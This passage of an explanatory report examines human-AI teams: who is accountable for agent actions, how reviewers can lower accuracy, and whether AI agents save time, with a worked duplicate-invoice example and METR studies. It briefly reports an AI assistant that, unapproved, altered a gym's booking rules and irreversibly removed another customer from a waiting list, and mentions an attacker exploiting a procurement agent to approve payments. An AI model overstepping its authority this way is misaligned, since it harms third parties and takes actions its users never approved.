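# When pairing humans with AI agents slows work and blurs accountability

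## What are human-AI teams, and what does it take to hold someone accountable?

In a human-AI team, one or more people and one or more AI agents produce a result together. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act towards a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Organisations now pair people with agents in finance, software development, customer service and recruitment, partly to get better work and partly so that somebody can answer for what the agent does.

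Pairing a person with an AI agent does not guarantee better work or clear accountability. A person who checks the agent's work may catch its mistakes, but may also miss them and only add a delay. A manager's signature may show who made a decision, or make the decision look reviewed when nobody examined it closely. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and computer scientists have written about these failures, but they use words like "team", "authority" and "responsibility" in different senses.

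### Agents and the people beside them

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses a language model's control over its own steps and tools. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also found no consensus, but its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists what agents usually have in common: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

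An AI agent's ability to act matters for accountability because its errors may already have taken effect when a person first sees them. A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until a person acts on it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither step, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

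How much an agent can do is a separate matter from how much it does unsupervised. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator: it may run all day without anyone watching, yet it can hardly affect anything. They treat autonomy as a choice that designers make, so that a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action. Their scheme has five roles for the user:

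- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and direction but may have no means of taking over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential step.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

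Roles differ somewhat inside an organisation, because the person who uses an agent is often not the one who answers for it. A co-worker does part of a task alongside the agent. A reviewer checks the agent's output, and an approver must consent before an action takes effect. A supervisor watches the agent run and can stop or redirect it. An owner answers for the agent whether or not they see its daily work. One person may hold several of these roles, and organisations often don't specify which. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a typical case in which a user authorises an agent to gather information and expects to keep the consequential decisions, but specifies only the desired result in the instructions.

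Whether an approver and an agent form a "team" is disputed. Some researchers reserve the word for partners who share a goal, communicate both ways and adapt their roles as they work. A broader definition requires only that they produce a result together, so it includes the approver, whose position raises the hardest questions about accountability. But an experiment on close collaborators may reveal little about someone who signs off finished work. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted the teams in 53 experimental papers into five types and came to doubt that findings from one type apply to another. In one study they reviewed, a person and an AI used facial recognition to admit staff to a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI took aerial reconnaissance photographs.

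Organisations pair humans with AI agents partly to improve performance. They may hope for augmentation, where the human and AI together do better than the human alone, or for the more demanding synergy, where they do better than either alone. Another reason is the law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt a "high-risk" system, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start of an agent's work does not meet that requirement. Invoice processing would probably fall outside the high-risk category, which covers uses such as hiring. Organisations also want to keep a human answerable. IMDA insists on this, but concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

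For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% reported that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers recruited the managers through a professional expert network, so the figure may not hold for firms in general.

### One wrong payment

Wiles and colleagues describe an agent in a finance department that reads each incoming invoice, matches it to a purchase order (the firm's record of what it agreed to buy) and drafts a short memo recommending payment, rejection or delay. It can ask for missing documents by itself, but it cannot release money until a manager signs. Such agents are also a security concern because they deal with money. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies,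 includes a scenario in which an attacker exploits a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments.

Things can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose a firm buys an invoice agent from a software vendor. A supplier that has already received €48,000 sends the same invoice again under a new number. The agent matches it to another open order with that supplier for the same amount and recommends payment. A manager approves the payment, one of 60 that day. The firm discovers the mistake a month later, when the real invoice for the second order arrives and no open order is left to match it.

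| Who touched the payment | What they had to go on | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's billing clerk | A mistaken belief that the first invoice was unpaid | The invoice, and nothing inside the firm |
| Vendor | How the agent matches invoices, and that its check for duplicates needs the archive of paid invoices | The agent's design and default settings |
| Firm's IT team | That the agent could read open orders but not the archive | The agent's access and permissions |
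| Head of finance | The expected savings and the number of invoices per manager | Whether to use the agent, which actions need approval, and the manager's workload |
| Agent | The invoice and the open orders | Its recommendation; it could also request documents |
| Manager | A memo reporting a match, with links to the invoice and the order; the archive only through a separate search | This payment, by refusing or delaying it, but not the agent's settings |

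The vendor knew the duplicate check needed the archive, and the IT team knew the agent could not read it. Neither told the other, and the manager knew neither fact.

### Accountability as a relation

A definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, helps establish who is accountable for the €48,000. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a single superior, a court, an auditor or a professional body. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his definition doesn't require the actor to hold public office.

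In the firm, the manager might be the actor and the head of finance the forum. The manager reports what she checked before approving. The head of finance asks why she did not search the archive, and then judges whether her answer is good enough. Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, though they need not follow every time. If they were impossible, the manager would only be supplying information. Consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an auditor can expose waste and leave it to others to act.

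This narrow definition excludes transparency and control, which organisations tend to count as accountability. A complete log of the agent's actions gives a forum evidence to examine, but nobody is held to account unless a particular person has to explain it to someone. A spending limit restricts conduct in advance without requiring anyone to justify it. An approval step is also a form of control, and it produces accountability only if someone can later question the approver and the answer may lead to consequences.

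The agent itself is hard to treat as the accountable actor because, although it can generate a justification on request, it cannot face consequences. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, observe that an AI, unlike a human team-mate, cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions. A manager interviewed by Wiles and colleagues said, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". The firm can switch the agent off or cancel the contract, but this controls the agent and perhaps penalises the vendor, without penalising the agent. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap that may open when people perceive the AI as responsible while only humans and organisations can face consequences.

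Six parties were involved in the payment. When many parties contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to work out who did what, which Bovens, following earlier writers, calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or start with the person at the top, who then questions those below. It can pick any member and make that person answer for everyone. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate, and thinks making one member answer for all suits only special cases such as small, collegiate bodies. But to judge individual contributions, somebody has to reconstruct a table like the one above, because real organisations seldom have one ready.

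Accountability is also distinct from causal responsibility, moral responsibility and legal liability. Everyone in the table has some causal responsibility, because their acts or omissions helped bring about the outcome. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a passage in which the political scientist Johan Olsen notes that establishing such facts is part of a forum's work. Those facts do not settle what anyone deserves, however. Moral responsibility usually depends on what a person could have known and controlled, so the IT team may be blameless if nobody told them what the archive was for. Legal liability means having to pay compensation or bear a penalty under the law or a contract. A contract could make the vendor bear the loss even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

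Two further senses are psychological. Felt responsibility is how far a person, while doing the work, sees its outcome as theirs to secure. Attributed responsibility is how far people hold someone responsible once they know the outcome. The two can differ widely. A manager who assumes that the software has already looked for duplicates may feel little responsibility for the payment when she approves it, and may still get most of the blame a month later. Of the two, only felt responsibility could have led her to search the archive before approving the payment.

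### The right to refuse and the means to decide

On paper, the manager decides which invoices the firm pays, but she may not control the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In the paper's theory, real authority goes to whoever has the information.

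Their basic model has a superior and a subordinate, who recommends a project. The superior learns enough to judge the options for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* on average, where *α* lies above zero and at most at one and measures how well their interests agree. If the superior keeps the right to decide, her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

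*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The left-hand term covers the cases in which the superior is informed and picks what she wants. The other term covers the cases in which she is uninformed and accepts the subordinate's proposal. Accepting is then her best option, because doing nothing yields zero and choosing blindly risks something worse. It is therefore rational for a poorly informed superior to rubber-stamp proposals. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

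In an invented example, if the finance manager properly investigates one invoice in ten and the agent reaches a recommendation on 95 in a hundred, the agent in effect decides 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the payments. The manager could refuse any of them, but if each archive search takes ten minutes, checking 60 invoices a day would take her ten hours. Aghion and Tirole name overload as one factor that moves real authority downwards, along with urgency and having several superiors.

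The theory fits software imperfectly because its subordinate is a person with his own interests, who works harder at finding good projects when he expects to be overruled less often. It is not obvious that an invoice agent has anything comparable. The argument about rubber-stamping still holds without this, as long as the agent's recommendations are usually worth accepting but sometimes wrong, and the manager cannot easily tell which are which.

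*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) turns the same distinction into a test: approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate the recommendation. The manager could override the recommendation, but her memo did not mention the archive that held the relevant evidence, and her workload left no time for further checks on most invoices.

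### Oversight arrangements

An oversight arrangement is the set of rules on who sees an agent's actions, who can stop or change them and when, and who answers for them. The main ones are these:

- Approval of every action: the agent proposes each step, and a person must consent before it takes effect.
- Approval of selected actions: the agent handles routine steps alone and waits for consent to those that the organisation has marked as consequential.
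- Live monitoring with power to stop: a person watches the agent at work and can halt it, but the agent does not wait for consent.
- Audit afterwards: someone examines a record of all or some of the agent's actions once they are complete.
- A named owner: one identified person answers for the agent's actions, whoever approved or watched them.
- Shared ownership: several people, or a whole department, answer for the agent jointly.
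- Successive reviewers: two or more people check the same action one after another before it takes effect.

Policy documents often use shorthand for some of these. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, for example, gives government bodies a choice between a human "in the loop", which usually means approval before an action, and a human "on the loop", which usually means live monitoring. Neither phrase specifies who is accountable for the agent, so an organisation needs a rule about ownership as well as one about checking. PwC Singapore set both for an application that drafts sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, specialists review and approve the text, while a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure suitable human oversight is in place.

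The firm that paid twice uses approval of selected actions. Its agent can follow up on a missing document on its own but must wait for a signature before making a payment. The firm has never named an owner for the agent.

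## When do a human and an AI together do worse than one of them alone?

The firm in the invoice example paired its agent with a manager to catch the agent's mistakes. If the manager alone would judge 80% of invoices correctly, the agent alone 90% and the two together 87%, adding the manager makes the firm's decisions less accurate than leaving them to the agent. The pair still achieves augmentation, because it does better than the manager alone, but not synergy, because it does worse than the agent alone.

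Synergy is the right test for a firm that could let the agent pay invoices by itself. Where a law or safety rule requires a person to decide, nobody can choose the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone accept augmentation as a useful measure for such cases in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024).

Experiments record performance in different units, such as correct diagnoses, minutes taken or ratings of quality. To pool them, researchers convert each result into a number called Hedges' *g*. They divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation (roughly, how widely individual scores spread around the average), then apply a slight correction for small samples. Suppose managers with an agent judge 75 invoices in 100 correctly, managers without one judge 70 correctly, and the standard deviation is 10. Then *g* is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a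 small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative *g* means the combination did worse than what it was compared with. A given *g* doesn't correspond to a fixed number of mistakes or euros, because it also depends on the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 20, the same five-invoice difference would give a *g* of about 0.25.

### What the pooled experiments found

In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI. An effect size is one measured comparison, and a paper can supply several. People working with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone,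 with a *g* of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Most of this research therefore could not show whether a human reviewer was making a good system worse.

The result replicates a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on older, non-generative AI. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The two meta-analyses share almost no studies. The newer one estimates a larger shortfall, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to conclude that generative AI has made matters worse. Some of the shortfall may also be a statistical artefact, because the analysts pick the baseline after seeing both averages, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. This should matter mainly where the person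 and the AI perform about equally well.

In the 2026 data, about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments, and the rest is chance variation from sampling participants. The average of −0.35 therefore does not predict the result for any particular finance department.

Some of the differences depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task alone. In the 2024 data, the combination did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54), and beat both when the person was better (+0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, which is below the AI. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues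 suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's answer over their own. The 2026 analysis adds that people improve most over working alone when the AI is the stronger partner, even though the 2024 data show the combination doing worse than the AI in that case.

The type of task also matters, though perhaps for the same reason. In the 2024 results, tasks that had people choose between options or give a number showed a loss (−0.27). Tasks that had them create something showed a gain (+0.19), but this is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. *AutoAnalysis* offers a possible explanation: the AI alone did much better than people at decision tasks, but about as well as they did at creation tasks. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that combined people with AI agents scored 87.8 on average, compared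 with 72.8 for the best AI-only groups. Approving an invoice is a decision task, however, so the loss is the more relevant result.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, screening 15,495 records, reading the papers that passed and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a separate auditing agent, built on another company's model, checked samples of the same size. The auditing agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on whether to include a paper; it could not get the full text for the other 17%. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. These samples are small, though, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes. The size of the shortfall also depends heavily on eight outlying experiments, and leaving them out shrinks it from −0.35 to −0.20. Its direction is more trustworthy,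 mainly because human researchers had already found a shortfall by hand in a different set of studies.

### The override arithmetic

Counting what a reviewer changes makes the loss easier to understand. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer overturns a share *o* of its right answers and repairs a share *c* of its wrong ones. The team's accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

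which adds the right answers she leaves alone to the wrong answers she repairs. This exceeds the AI's own accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ao*.

In other words, she has to repair more answers than she spoils.

Suppose an agent makes recommendations on 1,000 invoices and gets 900 right (*a* = 0.90). A manager who overturns 8% of the right recommendations (*o* = 0.08) and repairs 40% of the wrong ones (*c* = 0.40) spoils 72 and repairs 40. The team's accuracy is 0.868, below the agent's 0.90. The manager shows some discernment, since she is five times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so she would have to repair 72 of the 100 errors (*c* = 0.72) to break even.

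As the agent improves, the same manager does more damage relative to it:

| AI's accuracy (*a*) | Team's accuracy if *o* = 0.08 and *c* = 0.40 | *c* needed to break even if *o* = 0.08 | Highest *o* that breaks even if *c* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.816 | 0.32 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.72 | 0.044 |
| 0.95 | 0.894 | 1.52 (impossible) | 0.021 |
| 0.99 | 0.915 | 7.92 (impossible) | 0.004 |

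Once the AI's accuracy passes 1/(1 + *o*), here about 92.6%, even a reviewer who corrected every error would lower the total. The table unrealistically holds the manager's habits constant. She might overturn fewer recommendations as she came to trust the agent. She might also check less, and a better system's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

Real reviewers can do considerably worse than this invented one. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable. Participants saw advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers had chosen the listings so that exactly 75% of the advice was right. Participants overturned 28% of the right advice and corrected 39% of the wrong advice. To match the AI after overturning that much right advice, they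 would have needed to correct 83% of the wrong advice. They scored between 62% and 67% across the four ways the screen presented the advice, worse than the AI in every case.

The best version showed separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. It raised accuracy by about five percentage points over the plainest screen, but it did so by making people defer more to the AI. They followed right advice more often (77% against 68%) and overturned wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). *AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. If the AI is the stronger partner, people may gain from explanations because they defer more, without getting better at catching errors.

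Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive the same condition formally in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They assume that the AI is more accurate than the person, and that when the two agree, their shared answer becomes the final decision. They then prove that synergy occurs exactly when an override is more likely to be right than wrong. They also examined seven sets of clinical decisions, in which doctors judged a case alone, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Synergy appeared in three sets, and in all three the doctors alone had been slightly more accurate than the AI.

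Two of the seven make a neat comparison, because the doctors overturned the same number of right answers in both:

| | Inflammatory lesions in the small bowel | Activity of ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 78% | 83% |
| AI alone | 81% | 80% |
| Right AI answers overturned | 360 of 3,620 | 360 of 3,467 |
| Wrong AI answers repaired | 339 of 860 | 546 of 869 |
| Together | 80% | 84% |

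The doctors in the lesion study distrusted the AI little more than those in the colitis study did, but they corrected fewer of its errors. That was enough to make doctor and AI together perform slightly worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their data fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that people who know less about a task recognise fewer mistakes, and seven sets of decisions are too few to distinguish between the two.

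A reviewer may also lack the information needed to catch the AI's mistakes. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of several hundred radiologists by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and collaborators. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could use it did no better on average than those who could not, so the pairing did not achieve even augmentation. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent evidence when it often rested on information they had already seen. Similarly, the invoice manager and the agent both read the invoice and the purchase order, so when she agrees that they match, she adds almost nothing to what the agent has already established. For duplicates of invoices already paid, her *c* would be close to zero however carefully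 she read the memo.

The arithmetic also suggests that a reviewer should check only some of the agent's recommendations. Suppose the agent can flag the invoices it is unsure about. It is 96% accurate on 800 invoices and 66% accurate on the 200 it flags, so it still gets 900 right in all. If the manager reviews only those 200, with *o* and *c* unchanged, she spoils about 11 correct recommendations and repairs about 27 wrong ones. The team's accuracy is then 0.917. Her review adds about 17 correct decisions, compared with a net loss of 32 when she reviewed all 1,000 invoices. This gain depends on the agent being less accurate on the invoices it flags.

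Some experiments suggest that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone when they divide the work, although the older literature contains few such experiments. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, Hemmer and colleagues built an image classifier that kept the images on which its estimated confidence was higher than a person's and passed the rest to people. The combination scored 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists gave feedback on particular features of a patient's movement data and the AI made the assessment. Together they scored 93%, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI. Dividing the work does not always help, however. When Lai and colleagues had people edit summaries drafted by an AI, the results scored 5.5 out of 7, against 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

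These three experiments supplied only four effect sizes in 2024, too few to support a conclusion. In the larger 2026 analysis, dividing the labour was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. The analysis presents this as a lead for further experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways, and because it tested many such associations without correcting for the number of tests.

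### Can people learn to be better reviewers?

These experiments may understate how well people can work with AI, because most didn't tell participants whether they had been right, which gave them little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants feedback on outcomes. The average *g* for synergy was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help only people who can find out whether the explained answer was correct.

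The idea is plausible, since in the override arithmetic a reviewer who learns where the AI fails can raise *c* and lower *o* together. But the evidence is correlational. None of the ten papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks people were already good at. The estimates are also imprecise, and even the +0.30 has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Where the AI gave no explanation, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

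*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 1,511 people in total, that did randomise feedback. Participants estimated how likely it was that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some learned the true outcome after each couple, and some saw an explanation of the AI's prediction. Feedback made people move clearly further towards the AI's estimate. It reduced their errors slightly in one experiment, but in the other the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. Feedback worked no better when people also saw explanations, contrary to the pattern Berger and colleagues found.

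The gain was modest partly because feedback also made people more erratic. The share of revisions that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People who had followed the AI on one couple and found it was wrong tended to go against it afterwards. They were reacting to single outcomes, which are weak evidence about a system that is correct about 79% of the time.

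This is the most direct test of the claim, and it counts against the strong version, that feedback plus explanations would turn a loss into synergy. It doesn't refute a weaker version. Participants had only ten scored rounds to learn, and Ahn and colleagues compared people with and without feedback but did not examine whether either group beat the AI. Some opportunity to learn may still be necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, provided no explicit feedback and found no learning in the aggregate.

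Practice can also make the AI less useful by improving the person's own performance, which raises the standard a human-AI team must beat. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between an early round of experiments and a later one. By the later round, AI assistance gave no further benefit.

Feedback in an office is likely to be worse than in any of these experiments. The manager who approved the duplicate payment found out a month later, after approving more than a thousand others. To help her learn, the firm would have to tell her promptly which of her approvals and refusals were wrong, but it often won't know.

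### Agents that act, and errors that are rare

The coding by Berger and colleagues also shows that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis bear little resemblance to overseeing an agent at work. Participants typically made 30 decisions. Of the 370 effect sizes, 332 came from a single session, all came from laboratory or online settings, and none involved a person who had other tasks at the same time. Only two involved a system that carried out its own choice unless the person vetoed it. Nearly all the rest involved a system that gave advice and a person who decided. The results are therefore relevant to a manager who must approve a payment before it is made, but hardly relevant to a supervisor who watches an agent run and can stop it.

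Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, which is a poor way to value a safeguard. Let an uncorrected error cost *K* and a wrongly overturned recommendation cost *k*. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, review pays if

(1 − *a*)*cK* > *aok*.

For the manager who corrects 40 wrong recommendations and overrules 72 right ones, this holds whenever *K* is more than 1.8 times *k*. If wrongly refusing an invoice costs the firm €200 in late fees and apologies, and a wrong payment can cost €48,000, she may be well worth having even though she makes decisions less accurate on average. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where keeping people involved may be sensible if it leads to fewer rare but very serious errors.

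This holds only if they catch those errors. A manager might correct 40% of wrong recommendations by noticing misspelt names and wrong dates, and still miss every duplicate payment. The firm needs to know her *c* for the expensive mistakes, and the experiments are far too small to measure that. The 240 participants in the used-car study made 3,840 decisions in total, so an error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions would probably not have come up.

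## When does working with AI agents take longer?

A person working with an AI agent may take longer than they would alone, even if the two make fewer mistakes together than either would separately. The person spends time instructing the agent, waiting for it, reviewing its output and redoing whatever they reject. The agent saves time only if all of this takes less time than doing the task by hand.

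### The time spent on one task

Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a supplier report by hand. With an agent, instructing and waiting take 12 minutes and reviewing takes 20. If she rejects a share *r* of the agent's reports and rewrites those from scratch, a report takes her on average

12 + 20 + 60*r* minutes.

Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes alone. With an agent, she spends 32 minutes per task, including 20 reviewing the agent's work, plus another 60 redoing the task if she rejects that work. Using the agent takes longer on average if she rejects its work more than about 47% of the time. She averages 50 minutes if she rejects 30% and 68 minutes if she rejects 60%. The threshold is sensitive to review time. If review took 40 minutes instead of 20, using the agent would take longer once she rejected more than about 13%.

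She could also send rejected reports back to the agent. If every attempt has the same chance of failing, she then averages 32/(1 − *r*) minutes, which reaches 60 at the same 47%. Retrying is faster than rewriting by hand below that threshold and slower above it, so an analyst who keeps retrying an agent that often fails can lose more time than one who gives up early.

Workers surveyed by the research group Epoch AI reported rejecting far fewer than 47% of AI outputs. They kept about two-thirds with at most minor edits, revised 27% more extensively, and reworked or redid most of the remaining 5%. If the analyst had those rates and spent 30 minutes on each extensive revision, she would average about 43 minutes per report. But people presumably give AI the tasks it does well, and Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much workers edited and how much time they said they saved.

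The answer also depends on whose time the firm counts. Suppose the analyst spends 4 of the 12 minutes instructing the agent and 8 waiting, and does other work while she waits. Each report then takes 24 minutes of her labour before any rewriting, and she breaks even at a rejection rate of 60%. The customer still waits the full 32 minutes for the report. If a colleague does the reviewing, the analyst will record less time on her timesheet even when the two together spend longer than she would have spent alone.

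Time also doesn't measure all of the user's effort. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose measuring collaboration by comparing the user's effort with the quality of the joint result as the work goes on. They estimate effort from the number of rounds in which the user has to act or the amount of text the user has to read. They also measure how much the result improves after the agent's first full draft. In simulated travel planning, extra effort by the user often improved the result little or not at all compared with letting the agent work alone.

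Shen and colleagues also describe a mathematics professor who used AI to look for a proof of a new theorem. Most of the attempts contained subtle errors. One conjecture gave the professor a useful idea, but checking the flawed attempts took so long that the professor later judged that working alone would have been faster. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how review can take up most of the time when errors are hard to see.

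Frequent check-ins also take time and can worsen results. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave an agent ten research tasks, each running from an idea to a finished report. When they instructed it to consult the user before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24 on the benchmark, compared with 0.39 when it could not ask any. The agent received only automatic messages to continue, so the experiment captures the disruption without the benefit of useful answers. Ten tasks is also a very small sample. If a person had spent two minutes on each question, the 92 questions would have taken about three hours.

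### METR's slowdown and what came after it

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which AI made experienced programmers slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet as the model.

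Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. A firm that asks its staff whether an agent saves them time may therefore get the wrong answer, even if they have just used one for weeks.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence on the rest. Many of the factors that seemed to matter were specific to the setting, where experts worked on large, mature projects with strict standards. The arithmetic in the supplier report suggests that expertise could matter because someone who knows the code well needs little time to do the task by hand, so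 instructing the AI and reviewing its work can more easily take longer.

The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when more developers were using agents that could carry out whole tasks. The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
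|---|---|---|
| 16 in the early-2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of those 16, who returned for the second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits in the second experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept this restriction. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time, so its estimates probably understate the saving.

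Agents made task time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and could not easily say how long the first task had taken. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

METR's later work in 2026 also suggests a gain from AI but does not settle its size. From transcripts of seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that they finished agent-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have alone. It calls this a soft upper bound, partly because people may use agents for tasks that they would not otherwise have done. If a dashboard takes an hour to build with AI instead of two days by hand, AI saves that time only if somebody would have built the dashboard anyway. METR (2026)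 therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The median answers put the gain in value at between 1.4 and 2 times, but METR sees reasons to doubt that it is so large, and developers in the first trial had misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

The latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave AI to everyone, which avoided the problem of recruiting people to work without it. In this pilot, published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Better models can evidently save users a lot of time, but the pilot cannot show how either group would have compared with people working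 without AI.

### A person or an agent as a partner

METR's first two experiments compared tasks where developers could use AI with tasks where they could not. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared an AI partner with a human one. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another participant or an agent, and gave them 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could chat, write and edit text, choose or generate images, and do everything else a human partner could except submit an advertisement. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had, but nearly all of those with an agent guessed correctly.

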